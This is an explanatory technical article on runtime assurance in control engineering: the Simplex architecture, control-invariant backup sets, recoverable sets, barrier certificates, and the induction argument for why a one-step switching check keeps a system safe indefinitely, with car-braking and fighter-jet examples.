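# Control-invariant backup sets and why a one-step switching check can give unbounded safety

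## What a safety fallback is for

A safety fallback is a simple control rule, trusted in advance, that takes over a machine when its usual controller is about to put it in a state it may not be able to recover from. The usual controller can be a human pilot, a neural network or a large body of optimised software. Any of these may perform well, but nobody can prove what it will do in every situation. Engineers can still use such a controller by adding a small, trusted mechanism that checks its choices while the machine runs and overrides the dangerous ones. This approach is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems, and lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft.

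Each check covers a moment of normal operation plus a short emergency manoeuvre, yet if certain conditions hold, the machine stays safe for as long as it runs. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions.

### States, actions and a car near a wall

The *state* x is what one must know about a system now to predict what it does next. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The *action* u is what the controller chooses, here how hard to accelerate or brake. The *disturbance* w is what the environment adds, such as a headwind, a slope or a patch of wet road. A digital controller picks an action (or a simple feedback law), holds it for a fixed time called the *control period*, and then picks again. The next state is x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where f describes the physics of one period.

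Some states break a safety rule, as when a car has hit a wall. The rest form the *admissible set*, A. Being in A means only that no rule is being broken now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres he is in A, but if he is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, he will soon break the 30-metre rule.

Being *safe for all time* is a much stronger property. The state must lie in A now and at every later moment, including between decisions, for any disturbance within a stated bound. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety in this sense belongs to a system together with its control rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether a state is safe on its own. The same car at the same distance may be safe under one driver and unsafe under another.

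Ignoring disturbances, suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every 0.5 s. When the car is 15 m from the wall, the controller proposes to coast. The car would cover 10 m in the next half second and end up 5 m from the wall, so the proposal passes a check that only tests whether the next state lies in A. But a car at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. Even with full braking over the last 5 m, the car hits the wall at about 18.7 m/s.

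The check had already been useless for some time. Suppose the car had coasted from 39 m, already one metre too close to stop. The check approves coasting at 39 m, 29 m and 19 m, and first rejects it at 9 m. By then, full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to 17.6 m/s.

### Why a longer prediction does not settle it

The natural response is to look further ahead. The controller would submit a plan, say for its next minute of driving, and someone would prove the whole plan safe before the car moves.

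This fails first because errors accumulate. Suppose the model of the car predicts its acceleration to within 0.5 m/s², a tenth of its braking power. That is hardly a bad model. But a constant error e in acceleration shifts the position by ½et² after t seconds, so the worst case is:

| Time since the last correction | Position uncertain by (either way) |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 m |
| 10 s | 25 m |
| 60 s | 900 m |

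At 20 m/s, a one-minute plan covers 1,200 m. If the proof has to allow for 900 m in either direction, nearly every plan will fail on a road with anything on it.

In practice, no driver lets an error run for a minute. A controller that measures its position and corrects for what it sees can keep the error small. But the proof must then cover the plan together with all the corrections the controller will make along the way, and predicting those requires knowing how the controller will react to things that have not happened yet. Nobody knows this for a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers have built neural controllers with provable safety, but that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

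Testing cannot easily fill the gap either. By one account, commercial aviation designers must deal with any failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme flies for anything like that long.

The other problem with a long plan is that it ends, so proving the car safe for sixty seconds doesn't prove it safe after that. The car could go the full minute without hitting anything and end it at 20 m/s, 5 m from a different wall. The half-second check has the same defect, and the longer plan only postpones it while taking much more computation.

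Short predictions are affected much less. The car takes four seconds to brake to a halt from 20 m/s, and in that time the same error in acceleration amounts to about 4 m, which a designer can cover with a margin.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture uses this to avoid needing a safety proof for the capable controller. It has three components. The *advanced controller*, which can be anything, proposes an action each control period. The *backup policy* is a rule simple enough to analyse in full; for the car it could be "brake as hard as possible until stopped". The *decision module*, which must also be trustworthy, either lets the proposed action through or gives control to the backup policy. The names vary widely. Hobbs and colleagues call the advanced controller "primary", and Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance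 of Autonomous CPS*, call the backup policy a "baseline controller".

The attraction is economic as much as anything. The job of proving the system safe does not grow when the advanced controller becomes more complicated, and nobody has to repeat it when someone swaps that controller for a new one. (Hobbs and colleagues add a warning here: the arrangement should increase confidence in safety, and it is no substitute for having some confidence in the advanced controller too.)

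The safety fallback was originally designed for swapping controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to help factory operators who were afraid to update their software. One anecdote in their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, concerns a research department that had improved a production process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot plant. The production plant ran on several hundred lines of control code whose author had left the company, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production completely, so the line manager rejected the improvement.

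The standard protection against computer failure was to run copies of the software on several machines and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues saw two problems with this. The copies share their design errors, so voting doesn't catch them. Voting also makes upgrades pointless or dangerous, because upgrading a minority of the machines changes nothing, while upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new software contains a bug. Sha and colleagues proposed letting the redundant controllers differ, provided that each met the same basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. A trusted "safety unit" would stand by to hold the plant in a safe state if the new software malfunctioned.

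To demonstrate the idea, they used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that the audience could improve the pendulum's performance but could not degrade it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) later presented the design to the American Control Conference in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. They examined the control problems it raises and applied it to a plasma deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) wrote for software engineers in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He questioned the common belief that diverse software makes a system more robust, and proposed a recovery scheme based on the principle in the title. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes the design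 as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one.

Sha's favourite illustration, given in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), is a programmer who has a slow sorting program that she can verify and a fast one that she cannot. She can still use the fast one safely. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the output is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer, or none in time, the slow program's output is used instead.

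Unlike the output of a sorting program, a steering command may be impossible to check for correctness. Sha argues that the command doesn't have to be correct, as long as the state it would lead to is still within the simple controller's stability margin, the region in which that controller can keep the system under control. If the command might lead outside this region, the system rejects it. Otherwise, in Sha's words, "we give it the benefit of doubt", and the system carries it out.

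He finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed by Boeing for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the old laws could still fly it.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the advanced controller is the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. They happen when pilots black out under high acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target.

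The system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain. According to AFRL, it scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow *if the recovery manoeuvre began*, and acts when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. The recovery ends as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground ahead.

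Much of the design effort went into keeping the system out of the pilot's way. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

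In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell into a dive and dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was making a third call to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

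AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts one more of each in *Auto GCAS*. Both counts depend on someone judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is not hard when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The counts are good evidence that the fallback works in practice, but they are not a guarantee. AFRL does not offer one either, and puts the share of such accidents that the system can prevent at 98 percent. The system is also designed to stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Other services evidently find the record persuasive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two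 more types of jet.

Auto GCAS lets a pilot dive as steeply as he likes, as long as a roll and a pull-up would still save the aircraft. The same rule fixes the check on the car. The decision module should accept an action only if, after one control period of it, the brakes could still stop the car short of the wall. At 55 m, the advanced controller proposes to coast. That would leave 45 m and the brakes need 40, so the decision module accepts. At 45 m, the advanced controller proposes to coast again. That would leave only 35 m, so the decision module rejects the proposal and the backup policy brakes at once. The previous check had already established that braking from 45 m would work, and the car stops with 5 m to spare. Checking one step at a time is enough, without predicting what the advanced controller will do next, as long as a backup proved beforehand remains available.

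## Invariant sets and the recoverable set of a backup policy

A backup policy needs a set of states in which it can hold the system indefinitely. For the car, this can be a standstill short of the wall, where it can stay with the brakes on. A leaking water tank has no such resting state, and a pole balanced on a cart topples at the slightest push. For systems like these, the designer has to find a suitable set and prove that the backup keeps the system in it.

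The tools come from the theory of invariant sets, much of which predates the Simplex architecture. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the field with 178 references, and *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2015) is a textbook on the subject.

### Invariance in discrete time

Suppose a policy π chooses every action. A set S is *forward invariant* under π if the system never leaves S once it is inside. In discrete time, it is enough to look at a single step:

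f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S for every x in S and every w in W,

where W is the set of disturbances the designer has agreed to allow for. If no single step leads out of S, no sequence of steps does either. A set that passes this test for a whole range of disturbances is *robustly* forward invariant. (Many textbooks write "positively invariant". Both words mean that the property concerns only the future, so the system may have entered S from outside.)

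A set is *controlled invariant* if some policy makes it forward invariant. With disturbances, S is *robustly controlled invariant* if

for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w in W,

where U is the set of actions the actuators can deliver. The order of the clauses matters here. The controller has to pick u before it knows w, so one action must work against every disturbance in W.

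The backup set B must lie inside A and be forward invariant under the installed backup policy. Controlled invariance is not enough, because it guarantees only that some control strategy can keep the system in the set, and that strategy may not have been programmed. In an emergency, the machine can run only the backup policy installed on it.

In discrete time, checking only the edge of S is not enough, because the state can jump from inside S to outside it without landing on the edge. For example, take x⁺ = 5(1 − x²) on the interval [−1, 1]. Both ends of the interval map to 0, which is inside, but 0 maps to 5. Blanchini and Miani conclude that the only reasonable discrete-time test is the definition itself, which requires every point of S to map into S. They call this test a tautology. They also prove that checking the edge is enough for linear systems and convex sets around the origin, which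 covers many practical cases.

### A worked example

The smallest system that shows all of this has a single number for its state:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.2 and A = [−10, 10].

Without control, x moves 20 percent further from zero at every step. The backup policy uses u = −1.2x, which is meant to cancel this growth completely. The actuator cannot push harder than 1, so the policy clips u to the range from −1 to 1.

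We can assume x is positive, because the negative case is symmetric. When x is at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83, the actuator can cancel the growth, so x⁺ = 1.2x − 1.2x + w = w and the next state lies within 0.2 of zero. Above 0.83, the actuator is at its limit and the next state is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 + w, which is 1.2x − 0.8 in the worst case, w = 0.2.

| Current state | Backup action | Worst next state (distance from 0) |
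|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 4.1 | −1 | 4.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 5.2 |

Now consider an interval [−c, c]. If c is at most 0.83, every state in it can land anywhere within 0.2 of zero, so the interval is invariant as long as c is at least 0.2. If c is larger, the worst state is the one at the edge, and the interval is invariant when

1.2c − 0.8 ≤ c, that is, 0.2c ≤ 0.8, or c ≤ 4.

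So every interval with a half-width between 0.2 and 4 is robustly forward invariant under this policy, and any of them could serve as B.

### Admissible sets, equilibria and regions of attraction

The admissible set A = [−10, 10] is not invariant under this policy. If the state starts at x = 5 and w is 0.2 at every step, the state grows even though the backup applies its maximum control. It goes to 5.2, then 5.44, and after n steps it is 4 + 1.2ⁿ. It stays in A for nine steps and leaves on the tenth.

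An *equilibrium* is a state that does not change under the policy. With no disturbance, the example has equilibria at 0, 5 and −5 (for instance, 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5), and each is an invariant set with a single member. With a disturbance of 0.2, none of the three is invariant. The state moves from 0 to 0.2 immediately, though the backup keeps it from going further, while from 5 it can leave A permanently. An equilibrium by itself is therefore a poor choice of B unless the system is never disturbed.

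A system can stay in an invariant set without ever settling down. Yang, Islam and colleagues study a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 11 in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The backup controller fills the tank with a pump, switches the pump off and lets the water leak slowly, then opens a valve to drain it and starts again, so the level rises and falls forever. Blanchini and Miani show that a closed, bounded and convex invariant set must contain an equilibrium if the dynamics are smooth enough, but the system need not approach it. Even this requirement does not apply to the tank, because its controller jumps between modes.

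A *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the system converges to a given equilibrium. In the undisturbed example, every state strictly between −5 and 5 converges to 0. From 4.5, for instance, the state moves to 4.4, then 4.28, and continues toward 0. With w = 0.2 at every step, it instead moves from 4.5 to 4.6, then 4.72, and eventually leaves A. Using the undisturbed region of attraction as B would therefore include states that a modest disturbance can drive out of A.

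Convergence also concerns only where the system ends up. A drone can overshoot into closed airspace, which breaks the rule, and still converge to its hover point.

### Continuous time and Nagumo's condition

Between decisions, a physical system moves continuously. Its motion under a given policy usually takes the form ẋ = F(x), where F(x) is the velocity of the state. There is no next step to test, but because the state cannot jump, a trajectory can leave a closed set only through its boundary. Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that checking the boundary is therefore enough to establish invariance.

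The theorem assumes that each starting state has exactly one solution, defined for all future time. Under that assumption, a closed set S is forward invariant if and only if, at every boundary point x, the velocity F(x) lies in the *tangent cone* of S at x. Roughly, the tangent cone holds the directions that point into S or run along its edge. In Bouligand's definition, a direction z belongs to it if

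lim inf dist(x + τz, S)/τ = 0 as τ shrinks to 0,

so that a tiny step in direction z leaves S by a negligible amount, if at all. At interior points every direction qualifies, and there is nothing to check. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) applies the idea to the free space around a robot. At an obstacle, the robot's velocity has to point back into the free space or along the obstacle's surface.

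Engineers usually describe S by inequalities g(x) ≤ 0. For reasonably regular sets, the condition is then ∇g(x) · F(x) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0, meaning that g is not increasing along trajectories at those points.

In the car example, let d be the distance from the wall, with v and a the car's speed and maximum deceleration as before. The distance changes at the rate ḋ = −v, and under full braking the speed changes at the rate v̇ = −a. The boundary of A is d = 0. If the car reaches the boundary with v > 0, d is decreasing at the rate v, and the brakes cannot stop the car instantly. No policy can satisfy the condition at such a point, so A is not even controlled invariant.

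Now take the set of states from which the car can stop, d ≥ v²/(2a), and write g = v²/(2a) − d. Under full braking,

ġ = (v/a)(−a) + v = 0.

The state's velocity is tangent to the edge of this set, so if the car starts braking there, the state moves along the edge until the car stops, touching the wall. If the car coasts instead, v̇ is 0 and ġ = v, which is positive, so the state leaves the set immediately. The same happens with anything gentler than full braking, so the backup action is the only one that keeps a state on the edge from leaving the set.

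If solutions are not unique, the state can leave S even when the condition holds. Blanchini and Miani give the example ẋ = √x with S = {0}. The velocity at 0 is zero, so the condition holds, and staying at 0 is one solution. But the state can also stay at 0 until any time t₀ and then leave, following x = (t − t₀)²/4. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) rules out such cases by stating the theorem for locally Lipschitz dynamics, meaning that near any state the velocity changes at a limited rate as the state changes.

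Backup policies do not always meet that requirement. For example, full braking cuts out abruptly at zero speed. The theorem in this form doesn't cover such points, so they need a separate argument, even though a stopped car clearly stays stopped. With disturbances, the state's velocity must lie in the tangent cone for every w in W, and Blanchini and Miani again require the dynamics to be continuous.

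### Proving that a backup set is invariant

Sometimes the proof takes one line, as when the car is stopped with its brakes on and its next state is therefore the same as its present one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) lists similar rest states for other machines: a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering, and a swimming robot treading water. Some of these are unstable, and for those B must also contain states near the rest state.

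The most common way to obtain one is to find a function V that gives each state a number, as energy does, and that never increases under the backup policy. The states with V(x) ≤ ε form a *level set* of V. If V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) for every state x in this set, then V(x⁺) ≤ ε, so the next state x⁺ is also in the set. If ε is small enough for the level set to fit inside A, the level set can serve as B.

Such a V is close to a Lyapunov function from stability theory, which must also be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Bastani points out that safety doesn't require these extra conditions.

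With disturbances, V can rise inside the set as long as it never exceeds ε. The proof only requires that V(x) ≤ ε implies V(x⁺) ≤ ε for every w. In the scalar example, let V(x) = |x|. A disturbance at x = 0 can raise V from 0 to 0.2, but the interval [−1, 1] is still robustly invariant.

Finding V is easiest near an equilibrium, where the dynamics are almost linear. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which is to linearise the dynamics around an equilibrium that feedback can stabilise, find a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx for the linear system, and use one of V's level sets, which is an ellipsoid. Bastani gets both the policy and the matrix P from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that computes the feedback rule with the lowest total cost for a linear system. The function xᵀPx is then the total cost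 from state x onwards. Because the true dynamics are not linear, he still has to prove how large ε may be.

A *barrier certificate* needs no equilibrium. It is a function b that is positive on every unsafe state, is zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases as the system moves under the backup policy. A trajectory that starts with b ≤ 0 keeps b ≤ 0, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The states with b ≤ 0 form the invariant set.

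Nagumo's condition requires only that b not increase on the edge, where b = 0. Requiring this everywhere is stricter than necessary, but it keeps the condition linear in the unknown coefficients of b, which makes b much easier to find by computer.

Yang and colleagues applied barrier certificates to the Simplex architecture partly because the earliest method for it, based on Lyapunov functions, works only for linear plants with linear backup controllers. For the water tank, they use one function for each controller mode and require that a mode change never takes the system from b ≤ 0 to b > 0. The certificate covers levels from 0.0384 to 10.9709, nearly the whole safe range. The backup must start in a suitable mode, however, because with the pump running the certificate covers levels only up to 9.

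Both methods leave the engineer with the job of proving that some expression is never negative, for infinitely many states at once. If the expression is a polynomial, a computer can try to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

2x² − 2x + 1 = x² + (x − 1)²,

and the right-hand side plainly cannot be negative. Searching for such a decomposition is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle well as long as the system is not too large. A *sum-of-squares program* searches for the decomposition and for the unknown parts of the certificate together.

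Bastani's program looks for the largest ε. The function V only has to behave well inside the level set, so he requires

V(x) − V(x⁺) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0 for all x,

where λ is an unknown polynomial that is never negative. Inside the level set V(x) − ε is zero or negative, so the extra term can only make the inequality harder to satisfy. If it holds anyway, V cannot have increased. Outside the set the extra term is positive or zero, and V is free to increase.

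Any answer that a program of this kind finds is valid, but a failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The method can also restrict the advanced controller more than necessary. In a second case study, Yang and colleagues certified a car that has to stop at a sign at position 11.3. They could find a certificate only after moving the sign at least 1.3 units closer to the car, so the advanced controller can't use that stretch of road.

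Sum-of-squares solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and sometimes return wrong certificates. Yang and colleagues therefore used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas exactly, to search for states that violated each certificate's conditions. The solver took 1.1 seconds to find the tank's certificate and Z3 took only 0.2 seconds to confirm it, so there seems little reason to skip this check on a small system.

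However, Z3 checks the certificate against the model, which may be an approximation. The equations of a cart with a pole on it contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials, so Bastani replaced them with a fifth-degree polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee therefore does not apply to the original equations, but argues that the approximation is accurate enough for safety to hold in practice. That may well be right for a pole that never leans more than a few degrees.

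### Why the backup set alone is too small

Certification works best on small sets around well-understood states, so B tends to be small. The simplest way to use B is to let the advanced controller take any action that keeps the state in B, which is safe but often useless. If B contains only rest states, the decision module rejects every action that would set the robot moving, because the next state would be outside B, and so, as Bastani observes, the robot never moves.

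Making B somewhat larger helps only a little. Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to travel to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. B was a certified region around each upright resting position, so the cart and pole had some freedom to move. In one version, the decision module accepted only actions that kept the system in B. In the other, it also accepted actions leading to states from which a trained recovery policy could bring the system back to B within 100 steps. Both versions always kept the pole within its limit, but the cart confined to B hardly moved to the right.

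A car confined to its parked states would be safe but unable to drive. The decision module lets it drive as long as the brakes could still bring it to a parked state.

### The recoverable set

For a horizon of T control periods, the *recoverable set* R is the set of all states from which the backup policy brings the system into B within T periods and keeps it in A the whole way, whatever disturbances from W occur.

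Both requirements matter. If a backup trajectory ends in B but passes through a wall first, its starting point is not in R.

B lies in R, because a system that starts in B stays there under the backup policy. R lies in A, because the trajectory has to be in A from its first moment. Most importantly, R is forward invariant under the backup policy.

Let x be any state in R. Apply the backup policy for one period, with any disturbance w, and call the resulting state x⁺. Since x is in R, the backup policy reaches B from x within T periods without leaving A, whatever the disturbances, including when the first one is w. So from x⁺ it reaches B within the remaining T − 1 periods without leaving A. (If x is already in B, so is x⁺.) Therefore x⁺ is in R. The same argument applies to x⁺ and to every state after it.

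Some definitions require the system to be in B at exactly time T, and the proof then needs one more step. From x⁺, the old recovery reaches B after T − 1 periods, but the definition requires the system to be in B after T periods. Because B is invariant under the backup, the system stays there for the extra period.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) has this gap. It states the theorem for any backup controller, provided that some policy keeps B invariant, and its brief proof switches to that policy once the system is in B. But it defines R by where the backup controller would have taken the system at time T. Suppose B is the set of states in which the car is at rest, and the backup controller keeps pushing backwards after the car has stopped. The car then starts to reverse, so it may not be in B at time T, even if it started there. Chen and colleagues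 later assume that the backup controller itself keeps B invariant, which repairs the argument. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the definition of a backup policy.

Only the part of the backup policy that keeps the system inside B needs a proof in advance. Outside B, the proof requires only that the policy reach B. This lets Bastani train his recovery policy with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that comes with no guarantee. If the trained policy recovers poorly, fewer states qualify for R and the advanced controller has less freedom, but the states that do qualify are as safe as before.

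In the car example, R contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) from which the car can also stop within the horizon. With the same brakes as before, a two-second horizon excludes every speed above 10 m/s, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

In the scalar example, take B = [−1, 1] and write r for the half-width of R when the horizon is T. With a horizon of zero, R is just B and r is 1. Each extra period lets in the states whose worst next state lies in the previous interval. The worst next state from the edge is 1.2r − 0.8, so

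1.2 × (new r) − 0.8 = old r, that is, new r = (old r + 0.8)/1.2.

The pattern is clearer in terms of the distance from 4. Subtracting both sides from 4 gives 4 − new r = (4 − old r)/1.2. The distance starts at 3 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2 with each period, so

r = 4 − 3/1.2ᵀ.

| Horizon T | Half-width of R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 3.52 |
| 20 | 3.92 |

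We can check the entry for two periods, 1.92 (more exactly 1.9167), by applying the worst disturbance in each period. The state goes from 1.9167 to 1.5 and then to 1, the edge of B.

Every interval in the table has a half-width between 0.2 and 4, so each is robustly invariant by the earlier arithmetic. The designer can use any of these sets without finding the best horizon or waiting for the sequence to converge, and stopping at two periods is as safe as stopping at twenty. A longer horizon gives the advanced controller more room, but the decision module may have to predict further ahead at every check.

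The size of B matters less than one might expect. Suppose the designer could certify only the smallest possible interval, [−0.2, 0.2], which is a fifth as wide. The same calculation gives r = 4 − 3.8/1.2ᵀ, which is 3.39 after ten periods, compared with 3.52 for the wider interval. The two intervals' half-widths differ by 0.8, but after ten periods the values of r differ by only 0.13. So if a sum-of-squares solver can certify only a modest set, adding a decent recovery policy can still cover most of what a much more ambitious certificate would.

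Extending the horizon T does not always enlarge R. If the designer starts with B = [−4, 4], R is the same interval for every T, because the backup cannot bring any outside state into B under the worst-case disturbance. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that a backup policy also recover the system from all states in some neighbourhood of B. The interval [−4, 4] is still safe without that requirement. The viability kernel determines whether a different policy could keep the system in a larger set.

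## The induction argument and what each premise does

No state in the recoverable set R breaks a safety rule, and the backup policy keeps the system in R once it is there. The decision module therefore only has to stop the advanced controller from taking the system out of R. If it does this in every period, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

### The theorem and its proof

At the start of each control period, the decision module knows the current state x and the action u that the advanced controller proposes. It accepts u if, for every disturbance in W,

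- the system stays in A throughout the period, and
- the system is in R at the end of the period.

Otherwise it rejects u, and the backup policy controls the system for that period. At the next decision the advanced controller makes a new proposal, which goes through the same check.

*Theorem.* If the system starts in R, it stays in A for all time, no matter what the advanced controller proposes or which disturbances from W occur.

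The proof uses induction on the number of periods to show that the state is in R at every decision, which is slightly stronger than safety. This holds at the first decision by assumption. Now suppose it holds at some later decision.

If the decision module accepts the proposal, the two parts of the check guarantee that the system stays in A during the period and ends it in R. If the module rejects the proposal, the backup policy runs from a state in R. The system then stays in A during the period, because the definition of R requires the whole recovery to stay in A. It also ends the period in R, because R is forward invariant under the backup policy. Either way, the system is in R at the next decision and has stayed in A until then. All periods have the same length, so together they cover all future time.

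The induction has to be on membership of R, because being in A in one period does not guarantee being in A in the next, as in the example of the car 5 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, put the same check the other way round, as a condition for switching to the backup. Let η be the control period. Write Reach≤η(x, u) for all the states the system might pass through during the period, and Reach=η(x, u) for those it might be in at the end. The decision module must switch if

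Reach≤η(x, u) ⊄ A or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R.

In words, the module switches if the action could lead to an unsafe state during the period or to an unrecoverable one at its end. It must switch when this condition holds, but it may also switch at other times. Damare and colleagues note that a rule that switches more often is still safe. The condition also lets the system leave R during the period if it stays in A and is back in R by the end. Yang and colleagues, from whom Damare and colleagues took the rule, note that this gives the advanced controller more freedom.

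Bastani proves the theorem for model predictive shielding, his version of the method, in discrete time and without disturbances. His induction has the same two cases. For the case where the proposal is rejected, he writes that "clearly" the backup leads from one recoverable state to another. That step needs the backup to keep the system in B, but his general definition requires only that the backup's trajectory from any state in B be safe. A trajectory could leave B and never return while remaining safe, so the next state might not count as recoverable.

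The theorem still holds, because the proof works if we replace R with the possibly larger set of states from which the backup stays in A forever. Every state that passes Bastani's check belongs to that set, and the backup keeps the system in it, so both cases of the proof hold. The sets B that he later constructs are invariant anyway.

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) reduce the argument to the facts that recoverable states are safe and that the backup policy never leads out of them. So after a rejection, the system can take any action that ends the period in R, not just the backup's. Their planner searches for the most useful such action, and the system uses the backup's action only when the planner finds none.

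### Acceptance thresholds for the car

For the car, R is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10, if the horizon is long enough for the car to stop from any speed it can reach. The *margin*, d − v²/10, is the length of road that would remain in front of the car after an emergency stop.

The decision module accepts an action if the margin at the end of the period is zero or more. The car only drives forwards, so if it is short of the wall at the end of the period, it was short of the wall throughout, and the other half of the check needs no separate calculation. At 20 m/s with a control period of half a second, the thresholds are:

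| Proposed action | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 9.75 m | 19 m/s | 36.1 m | 45.85 m |
| Brake fully at 5 m/s² | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |

At 52 m, then, the advanced controller may coast but not accelerate.

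Full braking needs exactly the 40 m that membership of R guarantees. It leaves the margin unchanged, as the continuous-time calculation showed. In the last row of the table, the car covers 9.375 m and its stopping distance falls by the same amount. For any other acceleration u, a similar calculation shows that the margin shrinks by (1 + u/5) times the distance covered. Coasting therefore reduces the margin by 1 m for each metre driven, and accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces it by 1.4 m for each metre.

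Suppose the advanced controller is trying to hit the wall and always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The car starts 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Margin | Margin the proposal would cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 20 m/s | 60 m | 14.35 m | accept |
| 0.5 s | 89.75 m | 21 m/s | 45.65 m | 15.05 m | accept |
| 1 s | 79 m | 22 m/s | 30.6 m | 15.75 m | accept |
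| 1.5 s | 67.75 m | 23 m/s | 14.85 m | 16.45 m | reject |
| 2 s | 56.875 m | 20.5 m/s | 14.85 m | 14.7 m | accept |
| 2.5 s | 46.375 m | 21.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 15.4 m | reject |

After half a second of braking, the car is slow enough for one more burst of acceleration to pass the check. From 2.5 s onwards, every proposal fails, so the car brakes. The ride is unpleasant, but the car stops safely 15 cm from the wall. It stays there because the proposed acceleration would need 35 cm even from a standstill.

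### What fails when a premise is missing

The proof rests on six premises:

1. The system starts in R.
2. The check covers every disturbance in W.
3. The backup policy keeps the system in R.
4. The check and the backup's proof cover the motion between decisions.
5. The backup takes over at once when the decision module rejects an action.
6. The model covers everything the real system can do.

Without any one of them the system can fail, even if the other five hold.

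The induction argument requires the system to start in a recoverable state. If the decision module is switched on when the car is 39 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the car hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s, even though the module rejects every proposal and the brakes work perfectly. Damare and colleagues include this premise in their theorem, which guarantees safety "provided the system starts in a recoverable state". Bastani meets it by assuming the system starts in B, which for many robots means starting at rest.

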